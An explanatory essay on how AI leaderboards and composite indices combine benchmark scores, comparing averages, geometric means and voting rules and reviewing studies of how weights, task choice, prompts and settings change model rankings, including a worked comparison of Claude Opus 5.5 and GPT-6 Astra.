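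The geometric mean multiplies the two ratios and takes the square root, or the nth root if there are n tests. It favours X whichever model is the reference, because changing the reference divides every model's geometric mean by the same number. Y's result relative to X, 0.89, is one over X's result relative to Y, 1.12.

The geometric mean, though, treats equal ratios as equally valuable, so raising a score from 2% to 4% counts as much as raising one from 45% to 90%. An editor might reasonably think the first improvement trivial, since the model still fails 96% of the tasks. A single score of zero also makes the whole mean zero. Engineers objected that a geometric mean of computer speeds doesn't indicate how long a set of jobs will take. The geometric mean solves the problem of choosing a reference, but somebody still has to decide how much an improvement on each benchmark matters.

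### Recounting three old leaderboards

*Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) applied different voting rules to the published results of GLUE and SuperGLUE, two suites of language-understanding tasks, and VALUE, a suite of video tasks. The models ranked there, such as BERT and T5, are far behind today's, but the leaderboards had many systems and public scores, so the researchers could compare the rules on the same data.

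Their software offers eight rules. Plurality, Borda and Dowdall give systems points for their place on each task. Threshold favours the system that is last on the fewest tasks, and Baldwin repeats the Borda count and eliminates the weakest system each time. Condorcet has a winner only if one system beats every other head to head. Under Copeland and Minimax, that system wins if it exists, and the rules can also rank the systems if it doesn't.

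To measure independence, the researchers started with two random systems, added the others one at a time and counted how often an addition changed the order. The table gives the averages over 50 repetitions, along with the number of systems that ended up tied.

| Rule | What counts | Order changes, GLUE | Order changes, SuperGLUE | Tied systems, GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Scores | 0 | 0 | 1 |
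| Copeland | Head-to-head wins minus losses | 2.76 | 0.90 | 6 |
| Minimax | Size of the worst head-to-head defeat | 2.94 | 1.14 | 21 |
| Plurality | First places | 5.26 | 1.98 | 25 |
| Borda | Systems beaten on each task | 7.96 | 5.38 | 0 |
| Dowdall | 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third | 9.10 | 4.24 | 0 |

With 30 systems on GLUE, each repetition added up to 28 new systems, and the Borda ranking changed after more than a quarter of these additions. The Copeland ranking was much more stable and still separated most of the systems. Minimax and Plurality were also more stable than Borda, partly because they left many systems tied.

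The choice of rule also affected whether models appeared to have overtaken the human test-takers included as a baseline on the leaderboards, a claim people cared about at the time. Under Plurality and Dowdall, the humans rose 13 places on GLUE, to second, because they had the best results on several tasks. On SuperGLUE they came first under Copeland, Plurality and Dowdall, although a model had the highest average. No system on SuperGLUE beat all the others head to head when every task had the same weight.

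Rofin and colleagues then asked whether some set of weights would leave a given system unbeaten. On SuperGLUE, such weights existed for 10 of the 22 systems. For T5, one solution was to split all the weight equally between two reading-comprehension scores. The editor therefore still has to choose the benchmarks when their results are counted like ballots.

The best case for ballots came from a simulated purchase, in which the researchers compared seven models on accuracy, energy use and social bias. DeBERTa had the highest average accuracy but needed the most computation, and it didn't come first in any ranking that included the other two criteria. Counting ballots avoided the need to convert between percentages and kilowatt-hours, which averaging would have required. It still required weights, and the researchers chose 40% for accuracy and 30% for each of the others. With those weights,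 a single Borda count put DistilBERT first, while a two-step count, which ranked the models within each criterion before combining the criteria, put ALBERT first. Without weights, efficiency had the most influence only because each task had four efficiency measurements.

### When the ballots agree enough

Arrow's theorem requires a voting rule to handle every possible set of ballots. Real benchmarks don't produce every possible set, since a model that does well on one coding test usually does well on another. *Beyond Arrow* builds on this by identifying three patterns of ballots, each of which guarantees that majority rule gives a consistent order and meets Arrow's other conditions. For the first two patterns, the number of voters must be odd.

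Ballots are *single-peaked* if the models can be lined up, perhaps from small to large, so that each voter has a favourite spot on the line and ranks models lower the further they are from it on either side. On a test about human aging, a newer GPT-4 version ranked first on accuracy, GPT-3.5 on speed and an older GPT-4 version on answer length. All three rankings fit a line with the older GPT-4 in the middle, and that model beat each of the others by two measurements to one.

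Ballots are *group-separable* when any set of models can be split into two blocks so that each voter ranks one whole block above the other. This happens, for instance, when some models are both slower and less accurate than the rest.

*Near-consensus.* Any two voters disagree about at most one pair of models.

The researchers checked 83 sets of models against 42 combinations of HELM's measurements. Single-peakedness held in all 57 subjects for 41% of the pairings of models and measurements, group separability for 35% and near-consensus for 13%. At least one of the three held in all subjects for 46.5%. Each pattern guarantees a consistent order, but one can also occur without them, so consistent orders were much more common. Majority rule gave one in 93.65% of the individual cases, compared with 66.64% for random ballots.

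The rate of consistent orders depended on how different the voters were. Three measures of accuracy always gave a consistent order, and two measures of accuracy with one of efficiency almost always did. With one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency, the rate fell to 80.84%.

If majority rule gives no consistent order, *Beyond Arrow* recommends looking for a model that beats every other one. If there isn't one, the editor can publish the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it, and let readers choose from the group according to their needs. Of 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning datasets, 40 gave a consistent order, 21 had no consistent order but did have a model that beat all the others, and 18 gave a shorter list of candidates. Other researchers leave models unranked when the criteria conflict, as *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (Rodemann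 and Blocher, 2024) does for training algorithms.

These figures are encouraging for AI indices, but the voters were different measurements of one exam, not different benchmarks, and 60 of the 83 sets had only three to five models. Larger sets fitted the three patterns less often. Epoch AI found a strong common dimension in benchmark scores, which suggests that benchmarks mostly agree about which models are strong and which are weak. Disagreements are more likely among the leading models, where one is better at software and another at mathematics, and a cycle would matter most there.

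### Ballots are harder to rig

Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) make a different argument for ballots in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* They assumed that a developer could train a model on a task's test questions until it scored 100%, and calculated how many tasks the developer would have to corrupt to put the model first. The table gives the median number of tasks across all the models on each leaderboard.

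| Rule | MMLU: 57 subjects, 22 models | BIG-Bench Hard: 24 tasks, 4,507 models |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Majority rule | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

An average score is easier to rig than a mean win rate because cheating on one task can raise it more. If a model scores 30% on a hard task, cheating can add up to 70 points to that score. If the model already beats 90% of its rivals on that task, cheating can only raise its win rate there from 90% to 100%.

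Most of the models in the table are far from first place, and a developer with a strong model has more reason to cheat. On MMLU, corrupting five subjects was enough to put 14% of the models (three) first under the average, compared with 5% (one) under mean win rate. On BIG-Bench Hard the figures were 0.98% and 0.49%. In these data, mean win rate was harder to manipulate near the top, but only by a factor of two or three, and the confidence intervals overlap. The calculation also covers only training on test questions. It leaves out entering clones of a model, which can change the ranking under mean win rate but not under an average.

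### What ballots throw away

The obvious objection is that a ballot records which model won but not by how much. Suppose one model is 30 points ahead on long software projects and one point behind on two quizzes. Majority rule puts it second, though most buyers would pick it. The invented pair of models used to show the arithmetic of dropping a benchmark is a milder case. Model A led the index by one point, but the two benchmarks it won had half the total weight, so the models tie when ballots are weighted.

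Supporters of ballots reply that nobody knows how many points on one test equal 30 points on another, so the size of a gap is less useful than it looks. That is a fair reply when comparing accuracy with kilowatt-hours, but a weaker one when two tests both report the share of similar tasks a model completed, since a 30-point gap then plainly means more than a one-point gap.

Counting benchmarks like ballots also lets chance decide some votes. On a saturated test such as GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, a model with a true success rate of 93.5% would beat one with 94.5% about three times in ten if each answer were an independent draw. Such a test has little influence on an average but still gets a full vote in a ballot count, so an editor who counts ballots has even more reason to remove saturated benchmarks. HELM's newer leaderboard, HELM Capabilities, switched to average scores in 2025,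 partly because small score changes could shift the win rate and partly because the win rate depended on which models were on the list.

Grades are a compromise between ballots and scores. Each voter could rate candidates as good, acceptable or poor, and the candidates could then be ranked by their median grade. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this method meets all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades. Adding a model doesn't change the other models' grades. But the voters must mean the same thing by each grade, or a version of Arrow's impossibility result applies again.

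For benchmarks, the editor would have to define "good" by setting a pass mark, and the pass mark can decide the winner. In the same invented pair, a pass mark of 60 gives A two passes and B one. A pass mark of 58 still gives A two passes but gives B three, because B scored 58 on science and 59 on office work.

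## The view that an index should show how far its order depends on its choices

Model A wins the invented comparison with a pass mark of 60, and model B wins with a pass mark of 58. Neither mark is obviously wrong. Some statisticians conclude from cases like this that no single set of choices is right. They want a publisher to recompute its ranking under the reasonable alternatives and report which parts of the order stay the same. The handbook on composite indicators by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre includes this kind of robustness check among its ten steps for building an index.

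### From one removal to every weighting

The leave-one-out test is the cheapest check, because the publisher already has all the scores. In the invented table of four benchmarks, A led B by one point, and only the removal of coding put B ahead. But the test tries just one extreme change at a time, a weight of zero. A publisher can also look for the break-even weight, at which the two models tie. A is 8 points ahead on coding and 2 points behind on the other three benchmarks together. If coding has a weight of w and the others keep their proportions:

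A's lead = 8·w − 2·(1 − w)

A and B tie when coding has 20% of the weight. A comes first when coding has more, so a buyer who would give it less than 20% should prefer B.

A weight sweep changes all the weights together. A's advantages on the four benchmarks are +8, −4, +2 and −3 points, and its lead is the weighted average of these numbers. If every set of weights that adds up to 100% is equally likely, the share of sets in which A leads has an exact formula, with one term for each benchmark that A wins:

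share = Σ d_i³ / ∏ (d_i − d_j)

The product runs over the other three benchmarks. Here the formula gives 512/792 − 8/180, or 0.60, so A leads under 60% of all possible weightings.

Few editors would give factual recall 90% of the weight, so a sweep usually covers only weights that editors might reasonably choose. Suppose each of the four weights must lie between 15% and 35%. A's lead over B is a linear function of the weights, so a computer can find its highest and lowest values by checking only the combinations where the weights are at their limits. The results range from A leading by 2.45 points to B leading by 0.95.

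If the publisher allows every weighting, model A is sure to stay ahead of model B only if it does at least as well on every benchmark. Otherwise a critic can put all the weight on a benchmark that B wins. A publisher who ranks only the pairs that pass this test produces a partial order.

Rodemann and Blocher built such partial orders for three training algorithms on eight test problems, using two criteria, speed and final performance. They kept the eight orders separate and calculated how central each one was among them, on a scale from 0 to 1. The most typical order scored 0.65. The least typical, at 0.29, came from training an older kind of network on the text of *War and Peace*, where the simplest algorithm unexpectedly beat two improved versions of it. A benchmark editor could use the same calculation to find the test whose order differs most from the others, and then decide whether that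 test measures something valuable or is out of date.

### Every combination of choices

A multiverse analysis can test the other choices as well as the weights. The researcher lists every defensible option at each step, recomputes the result under every combination, and publishes all the results. Sara Steegen, Andrew Gelman and colleagues proposed the method in 2016 for psychology, where researchers can often reach opposite findings from the same data by cleaning it differently.

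For the invented pair, the editor can use the original weights or equal ones, take an ordinary or a geometric mean, and keep or drop the coding benchmark. These choices make a small multiverse of eight combinations.

| Weights | Mean | A's lead with coding | A's lead without coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | +1.00 | −2.00 |
| Original | Geometric | +0.44 | −2.14 |
| Equal | Ordinary | +0.75 | −1.67 |
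| Equal | Geometric | +0.22 | −1.84 |

Model A leads in all four combinations that include coding and in none of the others. Arguing about the weights or the type of mean is therefore pointless here, since neither can change the order of these two models.

The OECD handbook handles the same problem with random draws, because a real index has too many combinations to list. The designer lists the uncertain choices, such as which indicators to include, how to fill gaps in the data, and how to normalise, weight and combine the results, and gives each option a probability. A computer then draws thousands of random combinations and recomputes the index for each, which gives every country a range of ranks instead of a single one. The handbook calls this uncertainty analysis.

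Sensitivity analysis then works out which choice is responsible for the spread. For each choice X, the designer computes:

S = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

Y is the result, for instance a country's rank or the gap between two countries. The numerator is the variance of the average result as X changes, and the denominator is the variance of all the results. In the table above, the choice to include or drop coding accounts for 96% of the variance in A's lead, the type of mean for 2%, and the weights for almost nothing.

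In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) ran a small multiverse analysis of the instructions to an AI judge, varying the judging criteria, the task description, and whether the judge reasoned before its verdict. The judge, GPT-4.1, compared answers by GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini to 500 difficult prompts. GPT-4.1 mini won with 53 to 54 points out of 100 in the four setups with reasoning, but o3-mini was slightly ahead in the four without it, where GPT-4.1 mini scored 49.4 to 49.9.

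Yorke also ran the standard setup three times without changing anything. GPT-4.1 mini's score moved by about a point, which was enough to place it 11th, then 7th, then 11th again among 28 models. A publisher that tries alternative setups therefore needs to run each one more than once, or it may mistake random variation for the effect of a choice.

### Claude Opus 5.5 against GPT-6 Astra

The top of the Artificial Analysis index in October 2026 is a good place to try these checks. When the firm released version 5, Claude Opus 5.5 had 58 points and GPT-6 Astra had 57. Artificial Analysis announced both models' scores on four of the nine benchmarks and named only the leader on most of the others. Artificial Analysis (2026) had published Astra's scores on three of those in September, and Opus can't have scored more than the leader on any of them.

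| Benchmark | Weight | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Contribution to Opus's lead | Opus's lead without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 46 | 42 | +0.60 | 0.5 |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 68 | 64 | +0.40 | 0.7 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 59 | 63 | −0.60 | 1.9 |
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | 10% | 61 | 72 | −1.10 | 2.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 67 or less | 59 | +0.80 or less | 0.2 or more |
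| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 78 or less | 69 | +0.45 or less | 0.6 or more |
| GDP.pdf | 5% | 33 or less | 31 | +0.10 or less | 0.9 or more |
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | 65.6 or less | – | – | – |
| AA-Omniscience | 15% | – | – | – | – |
| Index | 100% | 58 | 57 | +1.0 | |

If the lead is exactly one point, AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience are the only benchmarks whose removal alone could put Astra ahead of Opus. Removing AA-Briefcase would do so if Opus leads by more than 133 rating points on it. Removing AA-Omniscience would do so if, for example, the two models guess wrongly at the same rate and Opus's accuracy is more than ten points higher.

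The contributions in the first four rows add up to −0.7, so the other five must add up to +1.7 for Opus to lead by a point. Terminal-Bench 4.0, AutomationBench-AA and GDP.pdf can supply at most 1.35 of that. If Opus did no better than Astra on those three, all 1.7 points come from AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience, and an index without these two tests, which are the firm's own, would put Astra a point ahead.

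Astra's 57 comes from its maximum effort setting, but the table's 72% on CritPt comes from its high setting. No model scored above 72%, so Astra's score at maximum effort can't be higher and may be lower. If it was 66%, CritPt contributed −0.5 points to Opus's lead instead of −1.1, and the lead without CritPt would be 1.7 points instead of 2.3. Dropping CritPt would put Astra in front only if Astra had scored below 51% at maximum effort.

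The two science benchmarks keep Astra close. Within that category Astra is 6.8 points ahead, while Opus is 3.6 points ahead on the other three categories together. If s is the weight of science:

Opus's lead = 3.6·(1 − s) − 6.8·s

The lead disappears when s reaches about 35%. Artificial Analysis chose 25%, but a buyer who runs a physics laboratory could easily prefer 35%.

Rounding and chance make the order less certain still. A result of 58 to 57 could stand for a lead of anything from zero to two points. If it was half a point, dropping FrontierCode would put Astra first, and the break-even weight for science would be lower than 35%. On Terminal-Bench-Science, each model tries 70 tasks three times, so a score of about 60% can have a standard error of up to 3.4 points from run to run, which is worth half a point on the index. By 17 November, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has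 the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), Opus 5.5 had 59 points and Astra still had 57, although no new version of either model explains the change. (Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had overtaken both.)

The effort setting affects the ranking more than any of the benchmarks does. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists the model at 57 on maximum effort, 55 on the next two settings, 52 on medium and 43 on low. Opus 5.5 gets only 35 on low effort, eight points behind Astra. It leads at maximum effort by using more computation, and costs $10.04 per task there compared with Astra's $6.24.

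A strict partial order would not rank Opus and Astra against each other, since each wins some benchmarks. Opus 5.5 leads three of the nine benchmarks, Astra leads two, and Claude Sonnet 5.5, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder Full lead one each, so no model can rank above any of these six. Kimi K3.1 Pro would share the top level with Opus because of its 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, although it is 12 points behind Opus on the index.

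Removing a single benchmark could put Kimi ahead of Opus only if Opus led Kimi by more than 80 points on a benchmark with a weight of 15%. The widest gap between them in the announced scores is 31 points, on HLE-Diamond. A publisher could sort models into tiers by how easily their order changes. Opus and Astra would share the first tier because modest changes reverse their order, and Kimi would belong in a lower one.

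Comparing rankings from different publishers provides a rougher check. On 6 October, Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* put Gemini 4 Argon at 68.9%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 63.1%. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis put Argon seven points behind Astra. Vals AI concentrates on fields such as finance and software, and the two firms may also have tested the models at different settings. The disagreement shows that Argon's place depends heavily on who is ranking, but it doesn't show which choice is responsible.

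### What publishers should disclose

Readers can do many of these checks themselves if publishers provide the necessary material. The case for publishing inclusion rules in advance came out of the debate over polling averages. Other proposals concern what publishers should report once they have the scores.

A dated change log is the easiest disclosure to provide. Artificial Analysis has one on its website, and its announcements of new versions list each addition and removal. But a change log doesn't preserve old articles. According to *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*, Artificial Analysis published its article on GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The article is now dated 9 September and compares models under the later version 4.3, so readers can no longer see there how Astra ranked at its launch.

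Publishers could also score the leading models under the old and new versions side by side. Opus 5.5 scored 58 points under both version 4.3.2 and version 5, while Astra rose from 53 under version 4.3 to 57 under version 5. The revision therefore appears to have cut Opus's lead from about five points to one, though small updates between versions 4.3 and 4.3.2 may account for some of the change.

The same goes for test settings and for runs excluded from the results. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two results for a test in which models explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal themselves. Astra scored 62.7% at maximum effort on the standard harness and 99.9% at high effort on one that let it keep its earlier reasoning between steps. Reporting only one of these scores would mislead some readers. Artificial Analysis doesn't publish results spoiled by persistent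 server failures, which is sensible, but a count of such cases would let readers judge whether they affected some companies more than others. Yorke asks publishers to report every setup they tried, how much each one changed the total and the individual verdicts, and how much both changed when they repeated a run with the same setup.

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every published leaderboard include an audit trail. The trail would cover what reviewers checked and removed, any unstated requirements the tests assume, what the publisher did about leaked questions, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of a benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the publisher would also report a separate score for that part.

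Ganhotra's main example is SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs. OpenAI introduced it in 2024, abandoned it in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. In July it found that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken and withdrew the recommendation. But OpenAI didn't publish which tasks failed its audit, so nobody else could drop them and see whether the order of the models changed.

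An audit trail covers the data but not the publisher's theory of what it is measuring, which is also a choice. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that an average score and an item response model define capability differently. Two models with the same accuracy can get different ability estimates if they fail different questions. Jo and Wilson don't think any one theory is best, and offer an "Evaluation Card" on which testers state and justify their assumptions.

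#### Funding and business ties

Artificial Analysis also works with companies whose models it ranks. It tested all five effort settings of Claude Opus 5 before Anthropic released the model (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced an alliance with Collinear AI, IBM, NVIDIA and Vercel to build a cyber defence index, which combines three benchmarks, some of them from the partners. IBM and NVIDIA also make language models. Artificial Analysis sells a service, Optima, that lets customers build their own benchmarks. The AI researcher Andrew Ng has invested in the firm, according to a disclosure in *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from his education company DeepLearning.AI.

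Epoch AI also has ties to AI developers. Google DeepMind researchers co-wrote the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which ranks the company's Gemini models. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, one of the benchmarks in the index, and in January 2025 Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open about the funding.

None of these ties shows that anyone changed a ranking. Early access helps readers because testers can publish results on launch day, but it also gives testers a reason not to annoy the developers who grant it. A list of ties is most useful alongside a robustness check that shows whether the order holds without a particular partner's benchmark. On AA-Briefcase, three models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google grade the work of their own companies' models and everyone else's. Artificial Analysis uses a panel to reduce favouritism, and it could also show how well this works by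 recomputing the ratings with each judge left out in turn.

### Cost, secrecy and the wish for one number

Publishers can object that this costs too much. According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*, evaluating the model once under version 4.3.2 cost $8,708. At that price, testing one model with three effort settings, two harnesses and three repeats would take 18 evaluations and cost about $157,000.

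That objection applies to new runs, which many of the checks don't need. Leave-one-out tests, break-even weights and weight sweeps use scores the publisher already has and take a computer seconds. For checks that do need new runs, Yorke recommends a small set of alternatives. A publisher could also repeat runs only for models within a few points of each other, since no plausible repeat would put Kimi K3.1 Pro ahead of Opus 5.5. Low effort settings are also cheaper. Opus costs a tenth as much per task on low as on maximum effort.

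Outsiders who know each model's score on a private benchmark can drop the whole benchmark from an index, but they can't drop only the questions with wrong answer keys. A publisher could release a table showing which models passed which questions, with the questions identified only by number. Outsiders could then measure how much the order depends on a few questions without seeing them, though they still couldn't tell which answer keys were wrong. Ganhotra wants companies to hold their internal benchmarks to the same standard as public ones, which would mean at least having an independent auditor check them and report the findings.

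Many readers also want a single number. A purchasing manager choosing among 200 models won't read a multiverse analysis. But the publisher can keep the number and print a range of ranks beside it, as Arena does with its rank spread. For Opus 5.5 in October, the entry might have been "58, first or second". Arena's range covers only uncertainty about the votes, so an index would need a wider one that also allows for the editor's choices.

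Separate rankings by subject are another compromise. They give a clear answer to readers who know which subject matters to them, and show other readers that the overall order depends on the choice of subject. For example, Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record score of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index.

The most serious objection is that someone has to decide which alternatives are reasonable, and this decision can determine the result. Suppose a publisher tests science weights up to 30% of the index. Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by at least half a point at every weight, so the publisher can call its ranking robust. A critic who allows weights up to 36% finds, with equally correct arithmetic, that Astra can win, and says the ranking isn't robust. A publisher can also pad the list with harmless variations. If it added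 ten more types of mean to the invented table and kept coding in all of them, A would win most of the combinations, even though the models hadn't changed. For the same reason, the share of combinations in which a model leads isn't the probability that it is better.

Yorke answers that the alternatives should be chosen before the results are in, so that a publisher can't pick the ones that suit it. Outsiders could also propose some of them, including developers whose models did badly. Break-even weights avoid part of the problem, because a statement such as "Astra leads if science counts for more than 35%" doesn't require anyone to say whether 35% is reasonable. But they deal with only one choice at a time. Once weights, effort settings and harnesses vary together, a publisher again needs a list of combinations, and readers have to judge that list just as they would the original index.

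## How often the choice of benchmarks and test settings changes the order

Since 2021, researchers have recalculated many AI rankings with different tasks, questions, prompts and scoring rules. Some counted how many models a biased author could put first by picking the most flattering tests. Others measured how often the order changes when nobody is trying to favour a model. Studies of cherry-picking produce more alarming numbers because a biased author can search hundreds of combinations for the best one.

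### Picking the tasks

Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, took the scores of 55 language models on the eight SuperGLUE tasks and ranked the models by average score on every possible set of four tasks. Six different models came first on at least one of the 70 sets, and there were almost 60 different versions of the top three, counting order. The number of winners doesn't show how often the winner changed, since one model could have come first on most of the sets.

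The researchers found similar effects elsewhere. They tested 32 image models on a suite of 19 tasks in three groups (everyday photos, specialist images such as medical scans, and scene structure), and each group had a different winner. On Long Range Arena, a suite for models that handle long inputs, the overall leader among eleven models wasn't first on any of the five tasks that the paper lists separately. Dropping a path-tracing task put the runner-up first, and dropping a task about nested list operations moved a model from outside the top three into first place. Dropping either of the two text tasks did not change the top of the ranking.

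In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) studied how a biased author could make a forecasting method look better by choosing which datasets to report. They ran 13 methods on 13 datasets of series such as monthly tourism or hourly readings from electrical equipment, then searched for the datasets that made each method look best.

| Datasets the author reports | Methods that can come first | Methods that can make the top three |
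|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54% | 92% |
| 4 | 46% | 77% |
| 6 | – | 77% |

Most papers in the field report about four datasets. By choosing which four to report, an author could present six of the 13 methods as the best, and ten as among the best three. Using six datasets instead of three cut the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40%. Informer, a well-known deep-learning method, ranked anywhere from 1st to 13th depending on the dataset, but its developers could have picked five datasets and reported it as the best.

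There are 715 ways to choose four datasets from 13, so these percentages show what an author can claim by picking a favorable four. They don't show how often an honest choice of four misleads.

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, drew random weights for the six benchmarks in the Open LLM Leaderboard, using results for 4,576 openly available models. In 38% of the draws, the model that leads under equal weights lost first place. That model ranked 441st on the leaderboard's mathematics benchmark. Two of the other benchmarks, BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro, ranked the models almost identically (a correlation of 0.96), so equal weights count much the same evidence twice. Random weights can be more lopsided than any editor would choose, so 38% probably overstates how often a realistic change in weights would change the leader.

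### Drawing different questions

An editor can also keep the subject matter and change the mix of questions. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2026) introduced BenchHub, a pool of 839,000 questions from 54 benchmarks. A model labelled the questions by subject, skill and other features. The researchers tested 15 open-weight models on part of the pool, then simulated 100 test sets of 1,000 questions for each of four ways of sampling: at random, balanced by subject, matched to the subject mix of the MixEval benchmark, and matched to the subject mix of the questions people ask on Chatbot Arena. Humanities and social science make up about a quarter of the Arena questions and more than half of MixEval.

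A model's average score differed by 3.4 points in English and 5.0 in Korean between the most and least favourable sampling methods. The researchers compared each model's ranks under each pair of methods, and a little over half of these comparisons showed a statistically significant difference. With 100 simulations per method, though, a test can detect a shift of less than one place, so a statistically significant difference may still be small.

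The clearest reversals came from changing the subject of the test. Between science questions and questions on art and sports, 31 of 105 pairs of models (29.5%) swapped order. When the researchers built a test for a legal chatbot, the two leading models swapped places. In the test for a guide to traditional Korean arts, the leader stayed first but the third-place model dropped out of the top five. A buyer with a specific use in mind would want these changes, because the general ranking doesn't measure how well models perform for that use.

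The labels are imperfect (87% accurate for subject in the researchers' check), and the pool may include questions that some models saw in training.

Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, tested how private data changes a ranking. Their benchmark, from Germany's federal printing company, ranks 39 models on work such as summarising official documents. They ranked the models once on all their datasets and once on only the public ones. For summaries, 12 models moved five or more places, and seven of the top ten stayed in the top ten. For question answering, 16 models moved that far, and six of the top ten stayed. Models near the top moved more than those near the bottom.

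Part of this movement is noise, since one of the private datasets has only 40 examples. On question answering, 16 models were statistically tied for first place. When the researchers weighted the datasets by size instead of equally, that group shrank to four. The weighting therefore affected both the order of the ranking and how certain it looked.

### Changing the settings on the same questions

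Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, kept the questions fixed and changed only how they were presented and how the answers were scored. Twelve open-weight models answered 3,679 multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks under 26 configurations. In 24 of these configurations, which combined six orders of the answer options with four prompt formats, such as options labelled with letters or with digits, the model wrote an answer. In the other two, the option whose text the model gave the highest probability counted as its answer. Parupudi argues that all these choices are defensible, and that published papers often don't report which scoring method they used.

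Four of the twelve models came first under at least one configuration.

| Model | Configurations won | Median lead, in questions | Rank on the reference setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma4-31b | 16 | 181.5 | 1 |
| qwen3-14b | 8 | 98.5 | 6 |
| llama3.3-70b | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| mixtral-8x7b | 1 | 3 | 11 |

Llama and Mixtral each won once, in the two configurations that scored by probability, and either result could have gone the other way. Gemma won all 12 configurations with plain or bracketed letters, and Qwen won all six with digits, mostly by wide margins. The median lead was 181.5 questions, or almost five percentage points. Replacing letters with digits changed the winner regardless of the order of the options.

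Gemma's score ranged from 31% to 89% on the same questions. Parupudi didn't separate wrong answers from answers that the harness couldn't read, so some of the low scores may reflect the format of the answers rather than a lack of knowledge. A buyer whose software reads the output the same way would still have a problem.

Parupudi also draws the stronger conclusion that the data don't support the leaderboard's order, because neighbouring models were tied or nearly tied on the questions that both answered consistently under all 26 configurations. The evidence for this is thin. Each pair has only 72 to 336 such questions, and they are probably the ones that are very easy or far too hard for both models, where no two neighbours would differ much.

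MTEB ranks embedding models, which turn text into numbers. It tests each model with one prompt per task, and the developer can supply that prompt. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) had AI models write about 40 sensible prompts for each of 11 tasks, checked them by hand, and ran six embedding models on all of them. When bge-large used its best prompts and the other models kept the defaults, it rose from fifth to third. If the other models were given their worst prompts instead, any of the six could finish first, including the one in last place.

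Kostiuk and Enevoldsen present that second result as an upper limit, because nobody controls the prompts used for competing models on a public leaderboard. The rise of two places is the realistic figure. They tested only small models, with up to 0.6 billion parameters, and only in English.

A test can also give different results when repeated with the same settings. When Yorke repeated the standard judging setup on the benchmark Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 mini's total moved by only about a point, but 21.2% of the prompts changed outcome, for instance from a win to a tie. The changes mostly cancelled out, with 56 prompts moving toward GPT-4.1 mini and 49 toward its opponent between the first two runs.

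Replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge had a similar effect. The total moved by 0.18 points, while 38.3% of the outcomes changed. Only 131 of 496 prompts kept the same outcome in all 17 runs with GPT-4.1. These changes in outcomes matter little for ranking two models, but they matter more to a developer who uses the individual verdicts to find a model's weaknesses.

### Close pairs and distant pairs

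Two models half a point apart can swap places for almost any reason. Swaps between models five points apart are harder to explain, and how often they happen varies between experiments.

Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, looked separately at pairs of models with close scores. They identified questions on which one family of models, such as Llama or Qwen, does better or worse than its general ability predicts, which an editor might reasonably drop as biased. They kept the less biased half of each benchmark, preserved the mix of subjects and difficulty, and ranked the models again. They chose the questions using models from one group of owners and ranked only models from the other owners, so that the selection couldn't be tuned to the models in the ranking. As a control, they did the same with 1,000 random halves.

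| Benchmark | Pairs within one point | Reversed on the less biased half | Reversed on a random half (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

The table covers pairs of models from different families. Only 2.5% to 4.2% of all such pairs, close or not, reversed. On MMLU-Pro, two models within a point of each other kept their order only slightly more than half the time. Even using a random half of the questions reversed between a ninth and a third of the close pairs. WinoGrande was the only benchmark where dropping the biased questions changed the order no more than dropping questions at random. No family gained on every benchmark, so an editor couldn't use this method to favour one company on all of them.

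In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) checked 394 claims that a model on the Open LLM Leaderboard is better than the one directly below it. They found that 391 lacked statistical support.

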